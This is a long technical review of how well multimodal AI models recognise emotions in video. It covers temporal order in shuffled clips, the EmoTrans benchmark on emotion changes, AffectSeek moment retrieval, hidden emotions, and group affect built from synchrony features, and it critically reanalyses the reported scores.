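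An earlier experiment by Chen and colleagues separates the two more clearly. They trained their adapted image model on the same DFEW clips with and without extra repetition of rare emotions. The repetition raised recall for disgust from 1.4% to 25.5% and for fear from 34.7% to 50.2%, but lowered overall accuracy from 76.0% to 74.8%. On FERV39K, accuracy fell further, from 52.6% to 46.2%. Imbalance in the training data therefore does make rare emotions harder to recognise, at least for specialist models, and correcting it makes common ones harder.

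### Why the specialists lost more

A model's performance may drop after shuffling because it has lost useful information about order, or because the shuffled video is so unlike its training data that the model no longer works properly.

MAE-DFER's design makes the second cause likely. Sun, Lian and Liu (2023) explain in *MAE-DFER* that the network converts video into tokens that each cover a small patch of the picture in two successive frames. During its initial training, the network sees only a small part of each video and learns to reconstruct the rest, including the difference between one frame and the next. That difference is small in ordinary video, but shuffling can put a closed mouth next to a wide-open one, which creates large differences that correspond to movements no face makes. The specialist must then classify a kind of input it has never encountered, and part of its loss may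 come from this false motion.

Researchers can check this by training a model on shuffled clips as well as testing it on them. *Probing Identity-Specific Motion Signatures* (2026) did so with two video networks that identified basketball players from their free-throw routines. Shuffling lowered accuracy moderately when the networks could use the players' appearance, and much more when they received silhouettes without faces, shirts or texture. Because the networks had trained on shuffled clips, the larger drop is better evidence that order carried useful information. Agarwal and colleagues did not retrain their specialists on shuffled clips, so it's unclear how much of the 15% to 16% loss reflects order.

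### Whether the labels depend on order

A model can ignore the order of events without losing accuracy if the correct answer does not depend on that order. An annotator who must label Ana's clip with a single word may well choose "happiness" whether the clip plays forwards or backwards.

Several results suggest that DFEW's labels are mostly of this kind. When Chen and colleagues changed only their model's plain adapter, replacing it with one that compares frames, accuracy on FERV39K rose by just 0.24 percentage points. In Agarwal and colleagues' results, Gemini 2.5 Flash beat both specialists on DFEW, 0.601 to 0.573 and 0.565, and its score on shuffled clips (0.578) was still as high as theirs on clips in the right order. If order were essential for these labels, a model that barely uses it should not do so well.

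Part of Gemini's lead comes from disgust. The balanced test set uses 100 of DFEW's 146 single-label disgust clips, which leaves at most 46 for training. The specialists scored 0.058 and 0.020 on disgust, while Gemini scored 0.143. Without disgust, Gemini remains slightly ahead, averaging 0.677 against 0.665 for HiCMAE and 0.649 for MAE-DFER. On MAFW, HiCMAE beat Gemini and Gemini beat MAE-DFER. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim in the study's summary that even the most sophisticated multimodal models struggle to outperform specialists.

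The study assumes, but does not show, that micro-expressions are important. Neither dataset marks which clips contain them. For DFEW, students searched films for clips that showed one of seven expressions, and the single-label set includes only those on which most annotators agreed. Clips selected this way probably show their emotion for longer than half a second, so a system that missed every micro-expression could still do well on them.

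General video benchmarks have the same weakness. *What Happens When* (2025) reports that LLaVA-OneVision, an open multimodal model, kept more than 82% of its accuracy on nine video benchmarks when the frames were shuffled. The paper suggests that models infer a likely story from isolated frames and that the benchmarks don't test for more than that. *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* (2026) notes that comparing ordered and shuffled frames measures whether the order improves accuracy, not all temporal understanding.

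### Newer models and harder questions

Researchers can avoid the problem by writing questions that nobody can answer without the order, as in *TimeBlind* (2026). With shuffled frames, GPT-5's accuracy was 49.6%, about the same as guessing, and it got 3.0% on the benchmark's strictest score. These figures show that the questions require order, but they do not by themselves show how well GPT-5 uses it.

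Newer models use order to some extent when a task calls for it. In *Moment-Video*, shuffling the frames lowered the accuracy of Qwen3.6-27B from 27.3% to 19.4%, Gemma 4 from 24.4% to 19.2% and InternVL3.5 from 17.8% to 15.4%. The effect depended on the type of question. All three models did as well or slightly better with shuffled frames on questions about whether an event happened, but Qwen3.6's accuracy fell from 21.4% to 11.0% on questions about how many times something happened.

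Missing frames explain only part of the low scores on this benchmark. Human reviewers judged that frames sampled at 8 per second contained enough evidence to answer at least 278 of 300 questions, yet the open models checked answered only 21% to 32% of those questions correctly. If emotional clips are similar, sampling more frames will not be enough to make models notice brief expressions.

Other work suggests that some of the temporal information reaches the model but does not affect its answer. *ORDO* (2026) tested whether a simple classifier could use Qwen3-VL-8B's internal activity to tell clips of objects speeding up from clips of objects slowing down. The classifier was right 80% of the time using the video tokens in the middle of the network, but at most 62% using the final token, which the model uses to produce its answer. The paper then trained models on questions whose answers depend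 on order. Shuffling or reversing the frames lowered scores on a test of motion understanding by about 9 percentage points before this training and by 24 to 30 afterwards, because the models had learned to use the order and did better when it was intact. This is evidence that weak use of order is partly a matter of training and not a fixed limit of the architecture, as Agarwal and colleagues suggest.

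None of these tests concerns emotion, but *LongEmo* (2026) does. Gemini 3 Flash scored 87.6% on its questions about what caused an emotion and 57.9% on those about how an emotion changed. The paper attributes the gap to a weakness in tracking emotions across a whole video. Questions about change may also be harder for other reasons, and testing the model on shuffled frames would show how much the order contributes.

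### The experiment that would settle it

One of the 2026 study's researchers has already published a suitable method. In *Only Time Can Tell*, Sevilla-Lara, Zha and colleagues (2019) tested which human actions people can recognise only when the frames are in the right order. They showed viewers shuffled clips from 574 categories of action, alternating frames between the left and right of the screen so that the shuffling didn't create false movement. Viewers identified each action from a list of 5 to 15 similar ones. Only 50 categories were finally listed as needing order, but facial actions such as yawning and sneezing were especially sensitive to shuffling, and some emotional expressions may be too.

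The same procedure would work on MAFW and DFEW. People would label each clip in order and shuffled, using the same 16 frames that every model receives. If they did equally well on both, the multimodal models' insensitivity to shuffling would not be a defect on these datasets. If they did much worse on some shuffled clips, researchers could retest the models on those clips alone. Low scores that shuffling did not lower further would be good evidence that the models fail to use order where people need it. Researchers would also have to train a copy of each specialist model on shuffled clips. If that copy matched the original's score, the specialists' losses in the 2026 study came from unfamiliar input.

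Reversed clips would be a stricter test. Researchers could show a model Ana's clip and its reverse, and ask each time whether her smile is appearing or fading. A model that ignores order must give the same answer to both, so it can get only one right.

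## Can models tell when a person's emotion changes, and to what?

Current models can often tell that someone's emotion has changed in a short clip, but more than half the time they misidentify the emotion before the change, the one after it, or both. The main evidence comes from *EmoTrans*, a benchmark that Hu and colleagues published in April 2026 with results for 18 multimodal models, including three versions with extended reasoning switched on.

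### The clips and the four tasks

The 1,000 clips come from a collection of everyday videos of people and from CH-SIMS v2, a Chinese collection made for sentiment analysis. They cover 12 kinds of situation, including interviews, family scenes and emergencies. Three annotators screened the clips and agreed that an emotion changed in 724 and stayed the same in 276.

Two experts then labelled some clips as examples, and the trained annotators labelled the rest. For each person, they recorded the emotion before and after the change, when the change happened, and the visible or audible cues that supported their answer. When the annotators' timestamps differed by more than half a second, an expert decided.

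| Task | Question for the model | Items | Answer for Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Does each person's emotion change? | 1,000 | Yes |
| Naming | What is the emotion before and after? | 724 | Happiness, then neutral |
| Explanation | Why does it change? | 724 | Her smile fades when Dev produces the figures |
| Prediction | Given only the video before the change, what comes next? | 826 | Neutral |

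No task asks when the change happens. The annotators' timestamps serve only to cut the video for the prediction task.

These are the results for seven of the models, in per cent. GPT-5 scored the explanations as a text-only judge, and the average excludes those scores.

| Model | Detection | Naming | Prediction | Average | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 75.4 | 40.5 | 32.0 | 49.3 | 85.7 |
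| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 64.9 | 41.2 | 36.2 | 47.4 | 81.4 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 74.0 | 38.8 | 28.2 | 47.0 | 77.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73.7 | 38.3 | 28.5 | 46.8 | 82.3 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 74.7 | 36.5 | 28.9 | 46.7 | 82.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.8 | 26.8 | 26.2 | 40.9 | 82.7 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 69.5 | 21.8 | 20.3 | 37.2 | 70.2 |

GPT-5.4 had the best detection score and the best average, and Doubao was best at naming and prediction. No model's average reached 50%. The Gemini models received sound but GPT-5.4 and Doubao did not, so having sound did not guarantee a better score. Testing one model with and without sound would show how much sound helps.

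With seven categories, random guessing would be right about 14% of the time on prediction and 2.4% on naming, where there are 42 possible changes. A simple rule could do better, because many of the changes involve neutral or happiness.

### What the detection scores are worth

Of the 1,000 clips, 724 contain a change, but a program that always answered "changed" would not necessarily score 72.4%, because a clip with several people needs several answers. Comparing the models with that figure is therefore unfair to them. Only six of the 15 models in the main results beat it, and GPT-5.4 did so by just three points.

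Hu and colleagues do not state how they score such clips, but we can make a good guess from their results. GPT-5.4 was right on 80.6% of one-person clips and 56.3% of multi-person clips. These figures combine to its overall 75.4% if each clip counts once and about 213 clips show several people. The naming scores also imply 213 multi-person clips, all of them among the 724 with a change. The other 511 clips with a change would then show one person, as would all 276 clips without a change.

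Always answering "changed" would be right on 511 of the 787 one-person clips, or 64.9%. Each of the 13 models with separate one-person scores did better. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.0 Pro each reached 82.0%, making about half as many errors as always answering "changed" would. Doubao scored lowest, at 69.3%.

In multi-person clips, a model probably has to be right about everyone to score. The average model got 46.0% on these clips, which would be worse than tossing a coin for each person if partly right answers earned credit. The program that always answers "changed" would also do badly under this rule. The prediction task has 826 questions, one for each person's change, so the 213 multi-person clips should contain 315 changes. At least one person changes in every clip, and the remaining 102 changes mean that everyone can change in at most 102 clips. If the prediction task includes every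 change, the program would score at most 48% on multi-person clips and 61% overall. GPT-5.4's 75.4% is well above both limits, but the average model's 46.0% on multi-person clips may be no better than the program's score.

### Keeping track of several people

Models' average accuracy at detecting emotional changes fell from 77.0% on one-person clips to 46.0% on multi-person clips. Their average accuracy at naming the changes fell from 41.2% to 15.8%. Hu and colleagues attribute these drops to the difficulty of linking each cue to the right person over time.

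Part of the drop occurs because a model must be right about everyone in a clip. If its errors are independent, a model that is right about one person 77% of the time will be right about both people in a pair 59% of the time and about all three people in a trio 46% of the time. Of the 213 multi-person clips, 175 show two people and 38 show three to five. The last column below gives the expected score if the models read each person in a group as well as they read someone alone, counting the 38 larger groups as three people each.

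| | One person | Several people | Expected for several people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, average model | 77.0% | 46.0% | 57% |
| Detection, GPT-5.4 | 80.6% | 56.3% | 63% |
| Detection, Gemini 3 Flash | 82.0% | 43.2% | 65% |
| Naming, average model | 41.2% | 15.8% | 15% |
| Naming, GPT-5.4 | 48.3% | 21.6% | 21% |
| Naming, Qwen3-VL-8B | 33.7% | 2.3% | 10% |

The stricter marking can explain the whole drop in naming for the average model and for GPT-5.4. Detection poses a real additional difficulty of about 11 points on average and 22 points for Gemini 3 Flash. Small models such as Qwen3-VL-8B also struggled with naming in groups.

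The extra detection errors may arise partly because multi-person clips often show someone whose emotion changes next to someone whose emotion does not. By the count above, roughly a third or more of the people in these clips keep the same emotion. In the meeting clip, a model might detect that Ana's smile fades and wrongly report that Ben's emotion changed too. Researchers could check by asking about one person at a time, first with the others visible and then with them blurred out. Higher accuracy with the others blurred would suggest that the models were mixing people up.

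*Beyond Emotion Recognition* (2025), a benchmark with several questions about each video, found similar mistakes. Models missed emotional shifts most often in videos with several emotional interactions. They also relied on the setting, for example calling a scene "lively and chaotic" because of its bright, festive decorations.

### One emotion right, or both

Models named at least one of the two emotions correctly 74.0% of the time, but named both correctly only 35.6% of the time. Hu and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that models fail to capture how emotions develop.

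The gap between naming at least one emotion correctly (74.0%) and naming both (35.6%) may be weaker evidence than it looks. Those two rates add up to 109.6%, which must also be the sum of the average model's accuracy on the emotions before and after the change. The model therefore averages about 55% per emotion. If its errors on the two were unrelated, it would get both right about 30% of the time, slightly less than the actual 35.6%. GPT-5.4's figures, 82.7% for at least one and 46.8% for both, imply an average of about 65% per emotion.

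These rates are similar to what general models score when they give a single label to a whole clip (Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 63% on the balanced DFEW test). The naming scores are roughly what one would expect from a model that classifies two expressions separately and makes ordinary mistakes on each. A model could do the task by looking at one frame near the start and one near the end, so the scores don't show whether models have a special weakness in understanding change.

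The annotators' agreement gives a rough idea of how well people would do. Their kappa for the pair of emotions was 0.750, which means that two annotators agreed about 78% of the time if chance agreement is 10% (an invented figure). GPT-5.4 named both emotions correctly for 48.3% of people filmed alone. But Hu and colleagues report no score for people who took the test and hadn't helped to build it. The missing score matters most for prediction, where the model sees only what happened before the new emotion appeared. For example, if Dev's sheet of figures had arrived after the cut, nobody could have predicted Ana's reaction from the video.

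### Why explanations score 85.7

GPT-5.4 scored 85.7 for explaining emotions and 40.5 for naming them. The judge checks whether the emotional reasoning in the model's explanation matches that in the annotators' explanation. For example, the reference explanation might be that a woman's smile disappears and she looks down after reading a message, with happiness and sadness as the correct labels. A model that describes the same events but labels the second emotion neutral could have its explanation marked as a match and still get the naming question wrong.

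The judge is also not given the video, so it can compare two descriptions but cannot check whether the woman really looked down. A plausible story about bad news might match the reference even if the model guessed most of it from the setting.

Other results suggest that the judge's score measures something separate from recognising the emotions. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored higher than Doubao for explanations (82.7 against 81.4) but was far worse at naming emotions (26.8% against 41.2%). With extended reasoning, Gemini 3 Flash's explanation score dropped from 82.3 to 64.7, while its naming accuracy barely changed, from 38.3% to 38.7%. Extended reasoning had little effect on the other tasks, raising the average over detection, naming and prediction by 0.04 points for Qwen3-VL-32B, 0.17 for Gemini 3 Flash and 1.99 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

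*LongEmo* also uses an AI judge, and found a correlation of 0.872 between the judge and human markers on a sample of answers. A more direct check for *EmoTrans* would be to give its judge explanations that describe the right events but the wrong emotions. If those still scored around 80, the score of 85.7 would be weak evidence that the model understood the change.

### What the clips leave out

Most of the clips (707 of 1,000) last two to six seconds. Hu and colleagues chose short clips to make changes easier to identify, but a slow change cannot fit into six seconds. The rules about categories and unanimous agreement also exclude many subtle changes, so most of the remaining shifts are clear.

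Shifts are also much more common in this set than in ordinary life, and as with Dev's anger, the rarer they are, the larger the share of alerts that will be false. A detector that caught 85% of changes and wrongly reported a change in 24% of steady clips would match the best models' 82% on one-person clips. On a long recording in which only 5% of stretches contain a change, more than four in five of its alerts would be false.

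*LongEmo* tests whether models can recognize changes in emotion in longer videos, using scenes that average 1.3 minutes and 26 possible emotions. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest on this task, at 57.9%. Models built specifically for emotion scored between 0 and 15.7%, though the two that scored 0 may have failed to answer in the required format. On questions that ask for a whole sequence of emotions, every method's score fell as the number of stages rose.

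*EmoS* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better result. Gemini 3 identified emotional turning points with 82% accuracy in 50 monologues from films and television, about two hours in total. This is the strongest evidence that a current model can follow changing emotions over minutes. However, the monologues contain speech, and Guo and colleagues attribute part of the model's success to its understanding of the text. Turning points are also very common in these scenes, with 401 in roughly 700 sentences. If every sentence after the first in a monologue can bring a change, a program that always predicted one would be right about 62% of the time. Testing the model without sound or subtitles would show how much of its accuracy comes from faces and bodies.

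### Finding an emotional moment in a long video

*AffectSeek* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a test of whether a program can find an emotional moment in a video from a vague request, such as one from a user who remembers a touching scene. The test uses 2,976 videos from the Chinese site Bilibili, including vlogs, interviews and film clips, with an average length of 293 seconds. Annotators marked 16,292 emotional moments in them, and a language model wrote three requests for each, of the kind a user might type, beginning with phrases such as "Maybe it was...".

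The model must return the start and end of the moment, name its emotion from 13 categories and explain the answer. The location score is the overlap between the predicted and correct time spans, divided by the total time they cover together. If the moment runs from second 100 to second 118 and the model answers 109 to 127, the overlap is 9 seconds out of 27, and the score is 0.33. The table shows how often systems reached each of three score thresholds, and how often they also named the right emotion.

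| System | Overlap of 0.3 or more | 0.5 or more | 0.7 or more | 0.3 or more and right emotion | 0.5 or more and right emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8.22% | 3.88% | 1.54% | 4.62% | 2.14% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.88% | 6.81% | 2.63% | 8.14% | 3.72% |
| Qwen3.5 | 12.90% | 5.97% | 2.16% | 9.60% | 4.39% |
| AffectSeek | 33.33% | 14.44% | 3.33% | 15.91% | 4.55% |

These scores are very low. The moments typically last about 18 seconds, and a program that picked a random stretch of that length from a 293-second video would reach an overlap of 0.3 about 7% of the time, 0.5 about 4% and 0.7 about 2%. GPT-5.4 did no better than that, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did about twice as well at the 0.3 threshold.

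AffectSeek, the researchers' own system, splits the job among several AI agents. One finds rough candidates and narrows them down. Another checks each candidate against the request, discards weak matches and names the emotion. A third reviews whether the evidence supports the answer, and a fourth decides which of the others to call next. For one request about an injured character, the system first picked seconds 0 to 24, then narrowed the range to 8 to 20, which covered the main event. Qwen3.5 named the right emotion, but its selection ended at second 9, before the character stepped into a dark puddle.

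AffectSeek clearly finds more moments, but its lead in naming the emotions is uncertain. Its scores match 30, 13 and 3 correct answers out of 90 for location, and 14 and 4 out of 88 for location and emotion together, which suggests that Zhang and colleagues tested it on only about 90 requests. If so, its combined score at an overlap of 0.5 (4.55%, against 4.39% for Qwen3.5) comes from just four correct answers. Of the moments each system located at the 0.3 threshold, Qwen3.5 named the emotion correctly in about three quarters and AffectSeek in about half.

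Some of the difficulty comes from the requests. A request describing a vague memory of someone looking relieved may fit several scenes, but only one counts as correct. Almost a fifth of the videos contain more than nine marked moments. Without a human score, nobody can tell how many of the requests can be answered.

### Emotions that people hide

Suppose Ana is annoyed by the figures but keeps her face neutral. A system that reports "happiness, then neutral" has described her expression correctly but missed her annoyance. In *Beyond Multimodal Emotion Conflict* (November 2026), Wang and Zhou propose a way to test whether models can detect this kind of concealment. They have not yet built the dataset or run the experiment, so there are no scores.

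Wang and Zhou argue that conflicting signals, such as a calm face with a tense voice, are not enough to show that a person is hiding an emotion, because the person may have mixed feelings or an unusual way of expressing them. A person can also hide an emotion so well that no signals conflict. They therefore want three separate labels for each recording: the emotion the person shows, the emotion the person feels, and whether the person is hiding something. The label for the felt emotion would have to come from the person's own report or from the design of the experiment, such as showing a frightening film and asking the viewer to keep a straight face. Editing a sad face to look neutral would not work, because the edit gives no evidence of what anyone tried to hide.

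They suggest comparing a person's behaviour before, during and after an event. If Ana talks freely until the figures arrive, goes quiet for a minute and then relaxes when the subject changes, the pattern suggests that the figures bothered her. The argument is reasonable, but people also go quiet when they are reading. The experiment would need a comparison group shown equally demanding figures that do not annoy them.

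*Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026), one of two existing tests that come close to this problem, reports that every model it tested scored lower on hidden emotions than on apparent ones. In Chinese, GPT-5 scored 66.94 on apparent emotions and 57.60 on hidden ones, while Claude scored 66.95 and 48.16. In the paper's example, a junior colleague answers criticism with a pointed question, and most models mistook the restrained hostility for hurt feelings. A reader can solve that example from the words, so the scores are weak evidence of how well models read faces.

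Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MEGC2026*, tested two small open models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, on micro-expressions, which tend to appear when people try to suppress an emotion. On 24 short clips, the models had to choose between positive, negative and surprise. In three of the four set-ups, their scores were exactly what a model would get by giving the same answer every time. On 30 longer videos, the models' counts of facial expressions were wrong by 10 to 13 on average. They were also close to guessing when telling micro-expressions from ordinary ones, with an average recall of 0.50 to 0.55. Fan and colleagues trained the models for the long videos on recordings of only ten people, and much larger models might do better.

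### A test for subtle shifts

To find out whether models can follow subtle shifts, researchers would need clips in which the size of the change varies and is known. *Benchmarking Dynamic Affective Reasoning* (2026) lists two collections, Aff-Wild2 and AFEW-VA, that have valence and arousal ratings for every frame. Researchers could use such recordings to make clips in which valence changes by half a point, one point, or two or more points on a nine-point scale, over one second to one minute. Only some of the changes should cross from one emotion category to another. Half the clips should contain no change, and researchers should keep clips on which raters disagree.

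The clips should be silent, and the models and a new group of people should see the same frames. Both would classify the person's mood as having become more pleasant, become less pleasant or stayed the same. Showing each clip both forwards and backwards would stop a model from succeeding by learning that smiles usually fade.

Plain accuracy would be a poor score for this test. Consider two invented models that say "changed" at different rates:

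| | Says "changed" when there is a change | Says "changed" when there is none | Accuracy if 72.4% of clips contain a change | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 80% | 70.7% | 0.44 |
| Model B | 70% | 20% | 72.8% | 1.37 |

Their accuracies are almost the same, but Model A hardly distinguishes changes from steady clips. The measure d′, from the psychology of perception, captures this difference. It equals z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of clips with a change that the model labels "changed", F is the share of steady clips it labels "changed", and z converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. A d′ of 0 means the answers carry no information about whether anything changed.

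Researchers could then plot d′ against the size of the change. If a model detects subtle shifts, its d′ should rise gradually with the size of the change and stay above zero for every change that people can detect. If it only compares category labels, its d′ should be near zero for any change within a category, however large, and rise sharply when the expression changes category. Giving the model only the first and last frames would show whether it uses the frames in between.

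## Can a group's sentiment be computed from its members' expressions?

Even a system that read every face in a meeting correctly would need a rule for combining the expressions into one label for the group. The obvious rule is to average them. An average leaves out how people's expressions relate to one another, and some evidence suggests that including these relationships improves predictions. Researchers have rarely rated the members and the group separately in the same recording, so it is harder to test whether a group's mood is anything more than its members' moods.

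### Two views of group affect

*Work Teams Have Emotions, Too* (Barsade and Gibson, 2014) describes two explanations of a team's mood. In the "bottom-up" view, the team's mood is the average of the moods its members bring to it. Some websites for businesses apply this view by polling team members and averaging the answers. In the "top-down" view, the group changes how its members feel and what they show. Union members on a picket line may be angrier together than any of them would be alone, and Disneyland forbids its staff to express negative emotions in front of visitors.

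Sigal Barsade and Andrew Knight combined the two views in a 2015 review. They defined group affect as the members' affective states together with the way those states and the group's emotional setting influence each other. On this definition, the group's mood also affects its members. If a meeting turns gloomy, Chloe may become gloomier, and her gloom then adds to the mood that affects everyone else.

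The two views conflict less than they seem to. If the group changes how Chloe feels and she shows it, the next average of members' expressions will include that change. The disagreement is about whether an average leaves something out at any given moment, and whether the group's mood affects what members feel next.

An average certainly leaves out disagreement. These two invented groups have the same average valence on a scale from 1 to 9:

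| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm group | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Divided group | 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 |

The divided group might have just heard that Ana and Ben's project will get Chloe and Dev's budget. Few observers would call its mood neutral. A program can tell the groups apart if it computes the standard deviation as well as the average, so this example is a counterexample only to the simplest version of the bottom-up view, which uses the average alone.

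Timing is a harder problem. Suppose Ana's valence rises steadily from 3 to 7 during a conversation, while Ben's either rises steadily from 3 to 7 or falls steadily from 7 to 3. Ben's average and range are the same in both cases, so a program that combines only each person's average and range cannot tell whether the two cheered up together or one cheered up as the other's mood fell. To do that, it has to compare their expressions moment by moment.

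A plain average also gives everyone equal weight. Barsade and Gibson report that powerful leaders influence a group's mood more than other members do, so Dev's neutral face may matter more if he is running the meeting. The choice of cut-off can also change the label. If a smile counts as 8 and a neutral face as 5, the four people in the meeting clip average 6.5 at the start and 5.75 after Ana's smile has gone. If averages above 6 count as positive, the label changes from positive to neutral. With a cut-off of 5.5, it stays positive.

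### Rating a group every 15 seconds

Prabhu, Tsfasman and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Collective Group Affect*, collected ratings of a group's mood as it develops. They used 35 video-call discussions about the COVID-19 pandemic, most of them around 40 minutes long. Each had a professional facilitator and three to six participants, who had been strangers before the first of their three meetings. The researchers dropped the discussions that one facilitator had dominated.

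Eight students of organisational psychology rated the group's valence and arousal from 1 to 9 for every 15-second window, watching each discussion once for each scale. Every window received at least five ratings. The researchers shortened the windows from 20 seconds because the students in a pilot study found that the mood changed faster than that. To help raters use the numbers consistently, the team chose a short clip from the recordings to illustrate each point on the scale. Raters judged only what people displayed, so a sarcastic remark made with a smile counted as positive.

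Agreement was moderate. The researchers used a version of kappa that weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so that a 2 against an 8 counts 36 times as much as a 4 against a 5. The average over pairs of raters was 0.58 for valence and 0.41 for arousal. They also report Cronbach's alpha, which estimates how reliable the raters' combined score is, at 0.89 and 0.82. Alpha rises with the number of raters:

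α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here k is the number of raters and r is their average correlation, which was 0.64 for valence and 0.51 for arousal. Five raters with these correlations would give alphas of about 0.90 and 0.84, close to the reported values. The combined track is therefore fairly reliable even though any two raters often differ.

To build the reference track, the researchers averaged the ratings, giving more weight to raters who correlated better with the others. Mean valence is 4.84, close to the middle of the scale, with a standard deviation of 0.90, so most windows are near neutral and very few are strongly emotional. The participants were near-strangers on a recorded call, and people in that position tend to be polite.

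Researchers cannot use these labels to decide between the two views. During training, the students discussed both how to combine individual expressions into a group rating and how to follow the group's mood over time, so both views influenced the labels. Nobody rated the individual members, so the group rating cannot be compared with an average of individual ratings.

### Measuring how people move together

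Prabhu and colleagues computed features of two kinds. Synchrony means that two people's signals rise and fall together. Convergence means that the signals become more alike over time. The software computes them in stages:

1. It extracts signals for each person, such as the strength of each action unit every half second, head position, vocal pitch and loudness.
2. It compares the signals of every pair of people. A group of four has six pairs.
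3. It summarises the pairs with an average, a standard deviation, a median, a minimum, a maximum, and the gap between the most and least similar pair.

Suppose the software measures how far Ana and Ben raise their lip corners, on a scale from 0 to 5, over three seconds:

| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Ben | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

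The correlation between the two rows is 0.63. If the software shifts Ben's row one reading earlier, the overlapping readings match exactly and the correlation is 1. The synchrony features are the unshifted correlation, the highest correlation at any shift, and the size of that shift. Here that shift is half a second, which suggests that Ben is responding to Ana's smile.

Suppose Chloe smiles steadily at strength 4 while Dev's smile grows from 0 to 4 (readings of 0, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4). The correlation is undefined because Chloe's signal never changes, but the two are becoming more alike. The simplest convergence feature is the sum of the squared differences in the first half minus the sum in the second half. Here it is 41 − 5 = 36, and a positive value means that the gap has narrowed. Another feature is the correlation between the squared differences and time. A third is based on a statistical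 model of one person's early behaviour, and measures whether the other person's later behaviour fits that model increasingly well.

### Strong moods and similar signals

Prabhu and colleagues found that members' signals differed most when raters judged the group to be near neutral, and were most alike when raters judged it to be strongly positive or negative. The signals were also more alike for positive moods than for negative ones.

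The result is less informative than it seems, because averaging alone would produce much of it. If four people's valence averages 8 on a 9-point scale, their standard deviation is at most 1.7 (three at 9 and one at 5), whereas four people who average 5 can have a standard deviation of 4 (two at 9 and two at 1). If raters give a group an extreme score only when nearly all its members look very happy or very unhappy, the members of those groups will look alike even if they don't influence one another.

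This arithmetic does not apply to synchrony, since two people can have similar levels of expression without moving in step. But a shared event can also produce synchrony, as when a good joke makes everyone laugh at the same moment. There are also few windows at the ends of the scale to support the pattern. If valence ratings followed a bell curve, 99% would lie between about 2.5 and 7.2.

One of the convergence features is also hard to interpret. By the published formula, a negative correlation between time and the squared differences means that two people are becoming more alike, as in the Chloe and Dev example, where it is −0.97. However, the researchers treat higher values of the pair features as convergence. They may reverse the sign in their calculations, but if they don't, higher values of this feature mean that two people are becoming less alike.

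Experiments that change how people move together provide better evidence that moving together can affect mood. *Synchrony, Affect, and Perceived Autonomy in Virtual Robot-Facilitated Anxiety Support Groups* (2026) describes one in which researchers increased synchrony between participants, who then had more positive and less negative affect. In a well-known experiment published in 2002, Barsade placed a trained actor in small discussion groups, and the other members' moods shifted towards the one the actor displayed. Both results support the claim that members influence one another. That influence could pass from person to person, so it doesn't require a group mood separate from the members' moods.

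### Does moving together improve predictions?

Prabhu and colleagues also trained small networks to predict the group ratings. The basic version received only a summary of each member's signals, combined across the group, while other versions also received the synchrony and convergence features. They scored the predictions with the CCC.

The paper reports that the added features raised the average CCC from 0.313 to 0.445 when sound and video were used together. Its separate figures for these hand-designed features, 0.396 for arousal and 0.447 for valence, average 0.42, so the gain was probably a little smaller. With video alone, the CCC rose from 0.360 to 0.401. With sound alone, the synchrony features did worse than the basic ones, and the researchers suspect this is because most members are silent in many windows.

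The audio-visual gain is large because the baseline it is measured against is weak. The basic network scored 0.313 with sound and video, below the 0.360 it scored with video alone. Compared with the video-only score, the improvement is only about 0.06.

The networks that received the extra features on top of the basic ones had more inputs, and so probably more adjustable parameters, which may explain part of the gain. Researchers could check by training the larger network on mismatched pairs, such as Ana's signals and Ben's from a different part of the call. The number of features would stay the same, but they would contain no information about how Ana and Ben responded to each other. If the score stayed at 0.42, synchrony would not be the reason for the gain.

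A comparison with mismatched pairs would also show how much synchrony occurs by chance. The 2026 paper on support groups describes an experiment in which people in rocking chairs synchronised only modestly more with their eyes open than with their eyes closed. Raw synchrony scores can therefore overstate how much people respond to one another.

The best results, a CCC of 0.508 for valence and about 0.41 for arousal, came from a graph neural network, which represents each person as a point and each pair of people as a link. The network receives only the individual signals. It updates its description of each person with a weighted average of the descriptions of everyone in the group, and learns how much weight to give each pair. Another layer carries information from one 15-second window to the next.

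Prabhu and colleagues take the benefit of linking consecutive windows as evidence of top-down influence, in which the group's earlier mood affects its members. A simpler explanation is that moods last longer than 15 seconds, so the rating for one window helps to predict the next even if members' moods don't affect one another.

The test set is also small, at a fifth of the 35 discussions, or about seven. The groups met three times and the researchers kept all of a person's recordings on the same side of the split, so those seven may come from only three groups. A difference of 0.06 in CCC could easily depend on which groups were in the test set.

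### Five-second clips and the scene

Most other research on group affect uses short clips from the web, and raters judge each clip on its own. VGAF, a widely used collection, has 4,183 five-second clips of interviews, parties, protests and similar events, each labeled positive, neutral or negative. *Audio Visual Automatic Group Affect Analysis* (2023), which introduced the collection, reports that features of faces, the whole scene and speech were all useful for predicting the label.

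*Multimodal Group Emotion Recognition In-the-Wild Using Privacy-Compliant Features* (Augusma, Vaufreydaz and Letué, 2023) describes a system that recognises a group's emotion without isolating individuals. To protect privacy, it does not detect faces, measure body poses, count people or identify speakers. One network processes whole frames, another processes the sound, and the system combines the two. In a 2023 competition it labelled 75.13% of the test clips correctly. It was as accurate with five frames per clip as with 75, although the two versions gave the same answer on only 88% of the clips.

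An earlier system that did use information about individuals scored 76.85%. The difference is 13 of the 756 test clips, too few to show that this information helps. A program can evidently predict a group's label well without computing anything for each member, at least when the clips are short and come from the web.

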